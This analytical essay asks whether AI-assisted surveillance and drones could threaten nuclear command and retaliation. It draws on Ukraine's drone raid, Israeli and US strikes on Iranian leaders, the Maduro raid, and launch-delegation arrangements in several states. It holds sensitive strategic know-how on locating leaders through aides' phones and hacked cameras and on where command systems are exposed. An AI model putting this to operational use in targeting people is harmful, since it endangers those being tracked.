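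People planned this operation and flew the drones by remote control. Alfaro's *We Suspected the Ukrainian Drone Strike Was Destructive* mentions 18 months of preparation and AI software meant to help if a drone lost its signal. AI's role was modest, but better software would let a few operators control many more drones and make jamming less effective.

This is the clearest case of a disguised attack on part of a nuclear arsenal, and it left Russia's second-strike capability intact. Russia still had its submarines, silos and mobile launchers, and no small drone can break open a hardened silo. The bombers were vulnerable because they stood in the open at known airfields. Parts of a command system are just as vulnerable, including radio antennas, radars and airborne command aircraft while they are on the ground. An attack on those could delay an order without destroying any weapons.

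Guards, fences and air defences can stop a vehicle that tries to enter a base, but these trucks stayed on public roads, where they looked like ordinary traffic until their roofs opened. Hardened shelters would have protected the bombers, and keeping aircraft on the move makes them harder to hit. The defender has to pay for both measures every day, while the attacker has to pay for only one operation.

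The failure on the way to the fifth base shows how hard this would be on a larger scale. If each truckload has a 90% chance of arriving without an accident or being stopped by police, five truckloads would all arrive 59% of the time. Fifty would all arrive about once in 200 attempts, and an early discovery could alert every other base. A state attempting a disarming first strike could not tolerate partial success, as Ukraine could, because it would have to reach command posts and weapons across a whole country on the same day.

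Russia also did not treat the raid as the start of a disarming strike. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and the bombers had been firing missiles at its cities, so the conventional motive was obvious. Drones appearing outside American or Chinese bomber bases during a confrontation between the two countries would be much harder to interpret.

### Robots posing as people

There is no public evidence that anyone has built a robot that could pass for a human at close range, or used one to infiltrate a military base. It would need a convincing face, skin and voice, and would have to walk, eat and sweat in front of colleagues for months. It would need enough power to last a full shift without visibly recharging. It would also have to get past metal detectors, fingerprint readers and medical examinations, and be able to do the job.

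The harder requirement would be a personal history. Background investigators talk to relatives, neighbours and former teachers, and a robot has none, so its makers would have to invent them or steal a real person's identity. A human infiltrator can also use a false identity. Jeffery Pickering, a former Marine, joined the US Navy in 1979 under a false name. According to Ruder, Pickering stole 147 sheets of classified microfiche (film holding tiny images of pages) from a frigate, printed one of the documents and posted it to the Soviet embassy. The Soviets never replied, and he confessed a few weeks later. The Navy's checks had missed both the false name and the theft.

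A state that could get a false identity through the checks would do better to give it to a human agent than to a humanoid robot, because a human costs less and needs no disguise to pass as a person. If bases begin to use robots for patrols or repairs, an attacker could also tamper with one of those. It would have a reason to be there and would not need to look human. The one advantage of a humanoid spy is that it would have no former spouse who might report it to the FBI.

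## Whether leaders and command posts could be found and struck

An insider who knows in advance where a leader will be can be more useful to an attacker than one who tampers with equipment. Since June 2025, Israel and the United States have used such insiders, hacked cameras, phone data and AI to kill many of Iran's leaders in two wars, and the United States has seized the president of Venezuela. These cases are the best public evidence on whether decapitation is getting easier, although neither Iran nor Venezuela had nuclear weapons.

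### From scattered clues to an address

A leader who carries no phone still has guards, drivers and relatives who do. They leave traces, such as a car on a street camera or a phone in an unusual place, most of which reveal little alone. Software can work out which traces belong to the same person, learn that person's routine, and detect changes in it. Suppose five commanders each have a guard who passes a certain building one day in 20, for unrelated reasons. All five guards would pass it on the same day by chance only about once in three million days, so if they do, the commanders are almost certainly meeting.

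Before AI, analysts could find people in hacked footage, but only a few at a time. Kang and Mednick (2026), in *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent*, report that finding one person once took teams of analysts weeks or months, and that software can now do it in real time. A person briefed on Israel's operations told them that Israel had been copying images from almost all of Tehran's traffic cameras for years. At least one camera showed where people parked near the leadership compound, and algorithms helped work out their addresses and routes to work.

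A CNN report carried by ABC15 describes an Israeli system that takes in camera footage, intercepted calls, satellite images and agents' reports and produces a map coordinate. People check the coordinate before anyone acts on it, which is necessary because old data can be disastrous. *How AI is shaping the war in Iran* (Howard, 2026) attributes a US strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab to outdated data. Data on a person's location can go out of date within a minute, much faster than data on how a building is used.

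### Iran, June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, two days before a planned round of nuclear talks between Iran and the United States. Iranian officials had apparently assumed that Israel would not attack during negotiations, according to Euronews' *Israel's spy agency used AI and smuggled-in drones to prepare attack* (2025). Those killed included Mohammad Bagheri, the armed forces' chief of staff, and Hossein Salami, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards, the force that controls Iran's ballistic missiles. Over the 12-day war, Israel killed at least 30 senior commanders and, by Iran's count, 13 nuclear scientists, according to Deccan Herald's *Targeting Iran's leaders, Israel found a weak link*.

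Israeli planners wanted to hit 20 to 25 people in the opening strike because they expected the survivors to be more careful. With an independent 95% chance of locating each person, they would have had only a 28% chance of locating all 25. But the chances were not independent, because the same weakness exposed many of the targets. Although Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had ordered large contingents of bodyguards and warned officials against using mobile phones, the guards kept their own phones and even posted on social media.

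An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press (via Euronews) that AI had helped his colleagues sift their data since October 2024. His job was to list Iranian generals and where they worked and spent their free time. Spies and deception also mattered. ProPublica reports that Israeli hackers sent a fake message calling senior commanders to a meeting in an underground bunker, which Israeli aircraft then destroyed, killing 20 people.

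Reports conflict on how Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who led the Guards' aerospace force, died. Deccan Herald reports that he had taken refuge in a bunker when he was killed. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran's leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026) describes Israel adjusting the strike as he moved from an office to a nearby apartment. Only the second account is evidence that Israel could follow a moving person closely enough to redirect a missile in flight.

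On 16 June, Iran's Supreme National Security Council met in a bunker 100 feet below a mountain slope in Tehran. Everyone came in separate cars and none of the leaders carried a phone, but Israel still found them. Deccan Herald attributes this to a guard's phone, while Kang and Mednick report that Iranian lawmakers and an Israeli documentary attributed it to street cameras. Six bombs hit the entrances and exits, killing some guards outside, but everyone in the bunker survived. The power failed, the room filled with smoke and dust, and President Masoud Pezeshkian dug a way out with his hands.

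Iran immediately appointed new commanders, and about 18 hours after the first strikes it fired ballistic missiles at Israel in two waves (Institute for the Study of War, 2025). The delay probably had several causes, since Israel had also sent some 70 commandos to attack air defences and missile launchers from inside Iran. Khamenei survived the war. Israel's defence minister later said Israel had no opportunity to strike him, because he had probably gone into an underground bunker and stopped communicating. President Trump claimed at the time that the United States knew where Khamenei was hiding and could have killed him.

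### Iran, February 2026

Eight months later, Khamenei was much easier to reach. The CIA had been tracking him for months and learned that top officials would meet at a compound in central Tehran on the morning of 28 February, according to The Irish Times' *How CIA intelligence enabled the strike that killed Iran's supreme leader* (2026). The United States and Israel had planned to attack at night but moved the strike to coincide with the meeting. Israeli jets took off about two hours before their missiles hit the compound at around 9.40 a.m.

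The strikes killed Khamenei, the defence minister, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards and the secretary of the defence council. The chief of the armed forces' general staff also died in the campaign, according to the Middle East Institute. By late March, the Israeli military counted more than 250 other senior officials killed.

Israeli officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a new, classified AI platform searches the data Israel collects from hacked cameras, payment systems and internet hubs. Iran had built some of these hubs to cut off its citizens' internet access, and the messages of leaders' guards and relatives also passed through them. Raz Zimmt, an Iran specialist who once served in Israeli military intelligence, said AI lets Israel use data it could always collect but could not process before. CTech reported that the Financial Times had found that algorithms now do much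 of the tracking that used to require people to confirm sightings by eye. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp wrote in War on the Rocks that the Pentagon had used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in Iran.

Omer Benjakob, who covers cybersecurity for the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz*, was more careful in Michigan Public's *Old-school tricks and AI tech are weapons in the Iran war* (2026), describing data processing that Israel "used, or very likely used" and that a layman would call AI. Governments on both sides also have reasons to emphasise technology. Israel has agents to protect, and Iran would find it less embarrassing to admit that its cameras were hacked than that its own people were spying. The Guards' new commander said after the June war that Israel got most of its intelligence through technology, but a former Iranian vice-president said infiltration had reached the highest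 levels of decision-making.

Human sources were important in February. The News International reported that the Americans had one, citing two people familiar with the operation. According to an article in Just Security, a recruited source described Khamenei's routine. Public accounts don't show whether the attack would have failed without AI. AI probably made the most difference by letting Israel follow more people at once.

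The attackers achieved surprise partly through deception. Israeli generals kept their cars out of their usual parking spaces at headquarters the night before. Cyber operations disrupted Iranian sensors and communications as the attack began. But the United States had just completed its largest military build-up in the region in two decades, and negotiations had broken off. Khamenei was still above ground with his family, despite the tunnels and bunkers beneath the compound. "Nobody can explain it," a senior Israeli security official told The Philadelphia Inquirer. CNN's Israeli sources thought he felt safer in daylight.

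The campaign also had failures. Iran's top intelligence officer escaped. Khamenei's son Mojtaba was badly injured but survived, partly because he had stepped into the garden. In early March Israel bombed the building in Qom where the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the supreme leader, was due to meet. The members were meeting online and none of them was hurt. (An Israeli official maintained that the aim was to stop the meeting rather than kill the members.)

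### Who gave the orders afterwards

Khamenei had asked Ali Larijani, the council's secretary, to steer the country during protests earlier in the year, and had named Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of parliament, as his de facto deputy to command the armed forces if the United States attacked. The Institute for the Study of War (2026) cites *New York Times* reporting for both arrangements.

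The missile forces did not need to wait for orders from either man. Since about 2009, each of Iran's 31 provinces has had its own Revolutionary Guards headquarters, able to act if it loses contact with Tehran. The day after Khamenei's death, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that units were acting on general instructions "given to them in advance" (RFE/RL, *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses*). He also claimed that bombing the capital had "no impact on our ability to conduct war" (The Soufan Center, 2026). US Central Command counted more than 300 Iranian attacks on a dozen countries over two weeks (Farhadi, 2026, *Is Iran's regime at a breaking point?*). Israel killed Larijani in the third week, and the attacks continued.

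Analysts told RFE/RL that this independence made scattered units more likely to make uncoordinated strikes and navigation errors. Turkey said it had intercepted an Iranian ballistic missile on 4 March, and Azerbaijan accused Iran of firing drones at an airport the next day. Iran's armed forces chief denied both.

Mojtaba Khamenei had been in hiding since the attack of 28 February when the Assembly of Experts chose him as supreme leader on 8 March. By April, senior commanders of the Guards were making the main decisions on the war, according to Business Standard's *A new era and new leadership*. Couriers carried handwritten messages to and from Mojtaba in sealed envelopes, by car and motorcycle along back roads. Commanders did not visit him because they feared Israel would follow them. A Pakistani official briefed on the peace talks complained that Iran sometimes took two or three days to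 reply, according to i24NEWS's *IRGC consolidates decision-making power while new supreme leader takes back seat*.

In August, Mojtaba made six military appointments in 48 hours to fill gaps in the command structure (Sharifi, *Iran's Khamenei Rebuilds A Command Structure Gutted By War*). That month he also chose Mohsen Rezaei, who had commanded the Guards in the 1980s, to run the Supreme National Security Council. Azizi writes in *Tehran Games* (2026) that this effectively made Rezaei the leader's representative on war and peace. As of early December, Mojtaba had not yet appeared in public, and Iran was still keeping the Strait of Hormuz closed.

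### Venezuela, January 2026

The United States captured Nicolás Maduro in Caracas on 3 January 2026. More than 200 special forces troops took part and none died, according to CSIS's *Imagery from Venezuela Shows a Surgical Strike, Not Shock and Awe*. The raid surprised the public, but Dawn's *Mock house, CIA source and Special Forces* (2026) reports that planning and rehearsals had gone on for months. Maduro had boasted in September that the Americans could not hack a phone China had given him.

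The phone may not have mattered. The CIA had a secret team in Venezuela from August, sources in the country and a fleet of stealth drones that watched Maduro almost constantly, according to L'Orient Today, citing the *New York Times*. Defense One's *CIA cyber intelligence helped US forces capture Maduro, deputy director says* (2026) reports that in September the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, also credited the agency's cyber operatives and said that troops had reached Maduro within four minutes of landing. It is unclear from these accounts what AI contributed.

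Venezuela did not fight on. Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over as acting president and dealt with Washington instead.

The raid shows that a powerful state can find a single leader with old methods if it has several months, a source close to him and drones overhead. Finding 50 people at once that way would be hard, but a disarming strike on a nuclear state might require it. AI could help with this because it can follow many people at once.

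### Why Tehran is a poor guide to Moscow or Washington

Israeli airstrikes in 2024 destroyed much of Iran's air defences. The attacks of June 2025 and February 2026 crippled what was left, and Israeli drones then patrolled constantly over Iran. Nobody could keep drones over Russia, China or the United States like that at the start of a war. Without aircraft overhead, an attacker would have to rely more on satellites, hacked devices and agents, and would have fewer chances to confirm who was in a building.

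An attacker's weapons would also have to arrive before the target moved. Jets with a two-hour flight were fast enough to strike a morning meeting in Tehran, but jets approaching Moscow would probably trigger an alert long before they were in range. A ballistic missile is much faster, but warning satellites would detect the launch within minutes. The most dangerous attack of this kind on the United States is probably still the one Harvey describes, a cruise missile fired from a nearby submarine, which might give almost no warning. With better surveillance, the attacker would know when to fire it.

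Israel could also risk failure. Its missiles missed Mojtaba Khamenei and Iran's intelligence chief, and Iran replied with conventional missiles and drones, causing damage that Israel and the United States were willing to accept. Against a nuclear opponent, the attack could be catastrophic for the attacker if even one official with the authority and means to order a launch survived.

In other ways, the cases may understate the danger. Israel used conventional bombs against the council's bunker, and a nuclear warhead would probably have killed everyone inside. Officials also know more about their successes than they publish. Iran's intelligence ministry claimed to have foiled 13 plots to kill 35 officials in the months before the June war, but an Israeli official disputed this.

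### Bunkers, aircraft and scattered successors

Nuclear states protect command by putting command posts deep underground, keeping them mobile and spreading authority among several people, though not all states can afford all three. *Counter Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Jones, 2019) cites a finding that new nuclear states rely mostly on procedures, because they lack the money and expertise for protections such as hardened communications and mobile command posts.

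Better surveillance does little against a deep bunker, because an opponent probably already knows where it is and tracking doesn't make it easier to destroy. The bunker in Tehran was about 30 metres down, while Winter-Levy and Lalwani mention command bunkers at least 700 metres down. Surveillance can reveal when a leader is inside, however, and an attacker could then hit the entrances and antennas. The Iranian council survived, but its members had to crawl out of a dark room afterwards, and a government in that position would struggle to issue orders within minutes.

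Leaders are most exposed before they reach a bunker. Surveillance helps an attacker most against a leader who relies on keeping secret where he sleeps and whom he meets. It helps less against a US president, whose location is public on most days and who relies on warning, an aide with the codes and a line of successors.

An airborne command post is hard to hit because it moves fast. At 900 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere within 450 kilometres of its last known position when a missile with a 30-minute flight arrived. That is an area of about 636,000 square kilometres, larger than mainland France. If one warhead could destroy any aircraft within 10 kilometres, covering the whole area would take about 2,000 warheads. For a missile with a 10-minute flight, it would take about 225. Knowing where the aircraft was at launch is therefore nearly useless unless the attacker can also track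 it and redirect the missile.

On the ground, the US president's airborne command post is as vulnerable as the Russian bombers that Ukraine's drones destroyed, and an opponent can watch its base. It also has to pick up someone who can give orders, and during the false alarm of November 1979 it took off without the president.

Better surveillance threatens command posts on trucks more than those on aircraft in flight. Trucks move slowly, and an attacker could search for them with the same methods used to find mobile missile launchers. A launcher can stay silent until it fires, but a command post has to communicate to be useful, and its signals can give it away. Decoys that transmit would help, and Geist's argument that AI favours the hider may apply here.

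Dispersing successors protects against a single strike on a capital, but dispersed successors are probably more vulnerable to AI-assisted surveillance than bunkers or aircraft in flight. They can be tracked through their families, guards and phones, and few of them live as carefully as a head of state. Israel's hackers also got into Iranian databases that listed crisis headquarters and fallback locations for leaders. An opponent with that information could target leaders even after they disperse.

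Officials can hide better by cutting off contact, but then they are slower to act. Mojtaba Khamenei survived five weeks of bombing in hiding, though his injuries also kept him out of sight, and messages had to reach him by courier. A leader who relied on motorcycle couriers could not be reached before enemy warheads landed, so he could order retaliation only by forces that can survive the attack and fire later, chiefly submarines.

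AI-assisted surveillance has probably made it easier to kill political leaders in their ordinary surroundings and to find several of their successors at once. It has helped much less against deep bunkers and aircraft already in the air. The most exposed nuclear states are those with a small leadership, few alternative command posts and weak air defences.

### What would change this assessment

Reliable tracking of airborne command posts would matter most. An attacker would need sensors that could follow one aircraft among thousands over the opponent's territory throughout a missile's flight, and a missile that could be redirected on the way. Radar satellites that track moving aircraft would be a step towards this, and rivals would probably see them launched. A test against a cooperative aircraft would not show that tracking was reliable, because an actual command post could change course,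 switch off its transmitters or fly among decoys.

The best evidence that command posts on trucks can be tracked would be a state following all of an opponent's vehicles, including decoys, through a long military exercise and later learning that its tracking had been accurate. The state would have little reason to publish this. Outsiders might notice only the reaction, such as a government suddenly moving its command posts more often or putting more of them underground.

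Evidence that software could find people who had cut off contact would also change the assessment. Israel found Iranian leaders who had given up their phones, but only because people around them were careless or cameras recorded their travel. If Israel had located Mojtaba Khamenei during those five weeks, it would suggest that hiding no longer works even for a leader who accepts slow communication. Public sources don't show whether Israel located him.

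The theft of a nuclear state's dispersal plans could matter as much as any new sensor. It would expose many successors at once, and the government might keep using the plans, unaware that they had been copied. A state can reduce this risk cheaply by keeping the list on paper, changing it often and letting few people see all of it, though a plan few people know is harder to carry out quickly.

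## Whether retaliation stops when leaders or communications are lost

Iran's missile units kept firing after Khamenei's death because their commanders already had general instructions. Nuclear forces normally launch only on a valid order, so retaliation after a decapitation strike depends on whether anyone else can give that order and get it to them. Governments have prepared for this in very different ways and have published little about it.

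### Eisenhower's instructions

If a US president dies, the vice-president takes over. The speaker of the House of Representatives is next in the legal line of succession, followed by other officials. The law settles who is president, but the new president still has to learn that they hold the office, contact the command system and prove their identity.

In the mid-1950s President Dwight Eisenhower gave advance approval for using nuclear weapons in the air defence of US territory, and in May 1957 he approved a much broader policy. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) published the instructions that followed. They allowed some commanders, including the heads of Strategic Air Command and of US forces in Europe and the Atlantic, to use nuclear weapons in response to a nuclear attack on the United States or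 a major assault on US forces abroad if there was no time or no way to reach the president. Their authority lapsed once they could contact the president or a successor.

The instructions did not clearly distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on forces abroad, so if the Warsaw Pact had overrun the US army in West Germany with conventional weapons, the American commander there could have used nuclear weapons first.

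Eisenhower reviewed the drafts himself because he worried that someone might assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He thought that giving it to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", and he wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the text. According to the National Security Archive, he was particularly concerned that these commanders should not pass the authority further down without his approval.

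Daniel Ellsberg, who studied command arrangements in the Pacific around 1960, found that Washington lost contact with the Pacific headquarters in Hawaii for part of every day. During those outages, the commander there, Admiral Harry Felt, held the authority to use nuclear weapons. Felt had delegated this authority to the next level of command under similar conditions, and those officers' ships and bases also regularly lost contact with Hawaii.

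Kennedy and Johnson seem to have kept Eisenhower's instructions in force, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. Unnamed sources told the paper in 1998 that some elements still existed. Whether any exist now is secret. A secret arrangement like this helps a country retaliate after a decapitation strike but doesn't discourage an attacker who has never heard of it. Eisenhower's instructions did not come to light until the early 1980s.

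### A submarine cut off from its government

Britain relies entirely on submarines for nuclear deterrence and normally has one on patrol. In a crisis, the prime minister can name deputies who may order a launch if the prime minister dies, according to *United Kingdom* (2019) by Gower, a retired rear admiral who was responsible for nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence. In case the deputies die too, each new prime minister writes a letter to every submarine's commanding officer, and only the prime minister knows what it orders. Forces News lists four likely instructions: retaliate, don't retaliate, use your own judgement, or put the submarine under US or Australian command if possible.

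Gower says a commander may open the prime minister's letter only after a long and complex series of checks. *Letters of last resort*, a Wikipedia article copied on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes the 1983 procedure. If there had evidently been a nuclear attack on Britain, or if the commander had heard nothing from naval communications for four hours, the commander opened a first letter from the head of the fleet. That letter set the conditions for opening the prime minister's.

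British weapons have no permissive action links, and Gower infers from the letters of last resort that each submarine sails with everything it needs to launch. A British crew can therefore fire without any message from outside. The safeguards against an unauthorised launch are crew discipline and onboard procedures.

For US crews, by contrast, the U.S. Naval Institute (1988) described the basic principle that nobody may use a nuclear weapon without a positive command from the president or a successor. It warned that submarines would be ineffective without the stations that transmit this command. At that time, the submarines had no locks to enforce the rule. In 1992 a commission on nuclear safety recommended a physical barrier. As the Naval Submarine League explains, a critical part of the launch system would be kept in a safe on board, and the crew would receive the combination from outside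 when a launch was authorised. Unlike a permissive action link, this system doesn't lock each weapon. It was fully in place by October 1997.

On the public evidence, a US crew can't launch without an outside message, though how long the safe would resist a crew determined to open it isn't public. The United States also doesn't issue letters of last resort. The War Zone's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews* attributes this to the country's size and larger command system, which make it more likely that somebody with authority would survive to give the order. Pimpale supposes that submarines generally have a procedure for retaliating when they lose contact with their leaders, but his example is British, and the safe suggests that US submarines don't have one.

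Silencing Britain's government doesn't disarm the submarine at sea, and under the 1983 rule a long enough silence would have started the process that led to the letter. An attacker has to find the submarine or risk what the prime minister wrote. Even if it put the chance that the letter leads to a launch at only one in three, it would be running that risk of being hit by up to 40 warheads, the most that a British submarine carries.

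Cutting American submarines off from launch orders prevents them from retaliating only while they remain cut off. If the United States had just a 5% chance each day of restoring a link to its submarines and finding someone entitled to give the order, the attacker would have a 21% chance of keeping orders from reaching them for 30 days and a 1% chance for 90. Pimpale thinks all the links to submarines are vulnerable, and notes that the aircraft that relay orders to them are normally on the ground in peacetime. But he concludes that an attacker could probably only delay retaliation from submarines, not prevent it.

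### Whether Perimeter fires by itself

The Soviet Union first tested Perimeter, often called the "dead hand", in 1984. Nikita Khrushchev had spoken as early as 1959 of rockets that would "fire automatically", and many people believe Perimeter works this way.

HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a page on a radio hobbyists' wiki that draws on a book about the system, gives the most detailed sequence among the sources available here. Sensors look for signs that a nuclear weapon has hit Soviet territory. If they find any, the system checks whether the links to the General Staff's war room still work. If the links work and between 15 minutes and an hour passes without further signs of attack, the system shuts down, since officials who could order retaliation are presumably alive. If the links don't work, the system immediately gives launch authority to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker,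 bypassing the normal chain of command.

On this account, officers in the bunker decide whether to launch. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* takes a similar view and likens Perimeter to a former American system of rockets that, once somebody decided to use them, would have broadcast launch orders to the forces. Pimpale also believes Perimeter hands authority to people. He cites an interview with Andrian Danilevich, a retired Soviet general, who said the Soviet Union briefly considered a fully automatic system and rejected it because of the risk of accidental war.

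RAND describes an automated system that allows a launch "without oversight or real-time commands from national leadership". It treats a false attack warning from this system as one of three main routes to an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia.

The two descriptions are partly compatible. Officers in a bunker who act after Moscow has gone silent are also launching without oversight from national leaders, and the detection and transfer of authority may be automatic even if the decision isn't. The evidence for a human decision is better because it includes testimony from a senior officer and a sequence of steps, whereas RAND's phrase doesn't mention the bunker. But Danilevich was describing Soviet planning, and Russia could have secretly changed the system since. He also had some reason to make his old service look prudent.

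RAND's concern applies on either account. If sensors wrongly reported an explosion while the links to Moscow were down, a few officers in the bunker would have the power to launch and good reason to believe that their government was dead. They might have nobody left to ask, whereas Petrov could wait to see whether ground radars confirmed his satellite warning.

Moscow had a particular reason to want such a system. Soviet radars were not near the American missile fields, so Pimpale thinks they would have confirmed an attack too late for Moscow to launch before the warheads landed. Soviet planners preferred to absorb the attack and then retaliate, which required someone to survive and be able to give the order. According to the introduction to ChinaTalk's conversation with Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, another former arms control official, Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command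 and the United States doesn't.

### North Korea and China

Under a North Korean law of September 2022, if an enemy attack places the command system for the country's nuclear forces "in danger", a nuclear strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately" according to a plan decided in advance. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* interprets this as a signal that Pyongyang is ready to use nuclear weapons if someone tries to kill Kim Jong Un.

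"Automatically" probably doesn't mean that a machine decides. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) says the same law creates a command organisation, whose members Kim appoints, to assist him from the decision to its execution. According to the article, an order to send available weapons against assigned targets would probably be prepared in advance, and surviving officials would pass it on without reconsidering it. The article reports finding nothing in the law about a successor. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy analyst quoted in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*, thought the wording might mean that a senior official could authorise strikes if Kim were killed.

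Kim has good reasons not to name a successor. An heir could become a rival, or might choose to survive rather than retaliate, much as Maduro's vice-president chose to deal with Washington. But if Kim relies instead on an order to retaliate prepared in advance, nobody will have the authority to stop the war. If his enemies doubted that the order would get through, they would still have a strong incentive to kill him, and he would feel pressure to use his weapons early.

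In March 2026, about three weeks after Khamenei's death, North Korea revised its constitution. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) translates the new Article 89, which gives command of the nuclear forces to Kim's office and adds that he "may also delegate" authority over their use to the state's nuclear command organisation. The institute believes this is the first time North Korea has mentioned delegation, and suggests that Kim may be worried about mobile units losing contact with the capital as well as about his own death.

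According to 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026), the article only makes existing plans public, and the 2022 law already provided for delegation. That contradicts a piece the same website published in 2022. The 2022 piece seems right about the wording, since the passages that both pieces discuss provide for a planned strike, not for anyone other than Kim to decide. But North Korea may have had secret plans for delegation all along, and no outsider knows whether Kim has ever used them.

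Some press reports confused the two documents. IBTimes UK's *Launch to Whom?* presented the automatic strike as a new rule, but the wording it quoted was already in the 2022 law. It also quoted Andrei Lankov, a specialist on North Korea, who believed that the killing of Iran's leaders must have terrified Pyongyang. The attack on Iran may explain why Kim wanted delegation in the constitution, but not the law, which was passed more than three years earlier. North Korea posted the constitution's text on its official web portal in November 2026 (Reddy, 2026, *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers*), after keeping its constitution offline since March 2024 (Cole, 2026, *North Korea drops new constitution*). Kim evidently wants his enemies to read his instructions, unlike Eisenhower, who shared his with only a few commanders.

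Much less is known about China. Pimpale found no public description of how launch authority would pass to anyone else there. Hayes and colleagues describe China's command system as much simpler than the American one, but say China is now adding modern technology to it. Fear of decapitation has reportedly helped push China towards launch on warning, and a Chinese military document allows a retaliatory launch once China has confirmed that enemy missiles are on their way. Launching on warning protects the missiles only if someone is alive to give the order. If a first strike killed the leaders with almost no warning, China's forces would need either a secret delegation of launch authority or a surviving successor to retaliate.

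### How long a change of command takes

No government has published a figure for the extra delay, and Pimpale's estimates vary widely. He gives reasons for only one, a range of 5 to 15 minutes. From that range he chooses about ten minutes, partly because the officer about to take over can use the wait to study the attack and choose a response. He calls this estimate very rough.

The delay exists mainly because a backup commander has to be sure that the leaders are gone and not merely out of contact. Suppose a command post loses touch with the capital 20 times a year for harmless reasons, and that these outages last ten minutes on average and end at random, at a constant rate. If the post took over after ten minutes of silence, it would do so wrongly about seven times a year, compared with about once a year if it waited 30 minutes and once in 20 years if it waited an hour. A state that wants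 a fast handover therefore needs other evidence, such as a confirmed nuclear explosion.

A ten-minute delay can prevent missiles in silos from launching before they are hit. Suppose an attacker's missiles take 30 minutes to arrive and radar confirms the attack after 15. If the decision, the message and the crews' checks take ten minutes, the silos can launch with five minutes to spare. If a change of command adds another ten minutes, the launch comes five minutes too late.

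The margin disappears if the warheads come from a submarine near the coast, because they would arrive in about ten minutes. Pimpale cites two political scientists, Lieber and Press, who expected Russian leaders to need at least 15 minutes to respond, so most of the silos would be lost even if the leaders were alive. The delay also matters less if a government intends to wait anyway. A White House official said in 1997 that US policy was to confirm detonations before retaliating, and Pimpale thinks this is probably still the policy.

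A short delay hardly matters for an undetected submarine, and British missiles are normally at several days' notice to fire. Mobile launchers can also wait for an order once they have left their garrisons, but until then they are as exposed as silos.

### More people who can launch

Delegation makes decapitation harder because the attacker has to reach everyone who holds launch authority. It also increases the number of people who could launch by mistake, out of malice or because they were deceived. The table is based on the assumptions that an attacker has a 90% chance of killing or cutting off each person with authority, and that each of these people has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of launching wrongly.

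| People able to order a launch | Attacker stops all of them | Wrongful launch within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 3% |
| 7 | 48% | 19% |
| 70 | under 0.1% | 88% |

The real risk of a wrongful launch should be far lower, since delegated authority normally applies only in an emergency. The comparison still shows why Eisenhower wanted a short list. A 48% chance of success would already deter an attacker who needs near certainty, so adding 63 more people would improve security only a little while greatly increasing the risk of a wrongful launch. This assumes that the seven live and work apart.

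The conditions for using the authority matter as much as the number of people who hold it. An intruder can cut communications and might use faked voices or data to create the appearance of an attack, but faking a nuclear explosion to someone with good sensors is much harder. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the partly censored instructions to Strategic Air Command, required both a loss of communications and a nuclear explosion.

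| Arrangement | Needs evidence of a nuclear explosion? | Could silence alone start it? |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower's instructions to Strategic Air Command | Yes, an authenticated nuclear attack | No |
| Eisenhower's instructions for forces abroad | No, a major conventional assault was enough | No |
| British procedure, 1983 | No | Yes, after four hours, but only for the first letter |
| Perimeter, as usually described | Yes | No |
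| North Korea's 2022 law | No, "danger" to the command system is enough | Possibly, if Pyongyang blamed an attack |

North Korea's wording is the most dangerous because a cyberattack meant only to delay a launch, or even to spy, could count as placing the command system in danger. Analysts quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use* warned that delegating launch authority to lower commanders in a crisis would make a catastrophic miscalculation more likely. Those commanders might know less than Kim about what was happening.

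Goldstein and Salib think Washington could feel the same pressure to delegate launch authority if AI made it easy to assassinate a president with drones. That would be a return to something like Eisenhower's policy, and it would face the problem Ellsberg found in the Pacific, where commanders short of time or contact passed the authority on.

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in War on the Rocks that faster and stealthier missiles would leave a president too little time to respond, and that the United States might need an AI-based system that could detect an attack and direct a response decided in advance. The War Zone notes that automatic triggers have been controversial for decades because they might malfunction. Another objection is that saving ten minutes mainly protects missiles in silos, and the United States can retaliate from submarines without those missiles.

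Goldstein and Salib describe a dead hand, a system that launches a nuclear strike when a regular coded signal stops. It would make decapitation suicidal for the attacker, but any lost signal could start a nuclear war. If the signal were due once a day and had a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing to arrive each time, the chance of an accidental launch over 30 years would be about 10%. An intruder who meant only to delay American retaliation could trigger a launch by blocking the signal.

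## Whether keeping a human in charge of launch is enough

The rule on AI and nuclear weapons that governments come closest to agreeing on is to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person decides whether to use the weapons. A dead hand would break this rule. The rule guards against a launch that nobody chose, but an attacker can still try to prevent retaliation or provoke a mistaken launch by manipulating what the person in charge believes.

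### What governments have promised

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser called it the first such statement by the two countries. Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary made the same point. The statement is one sentence in an account of a meeting and is not binding.

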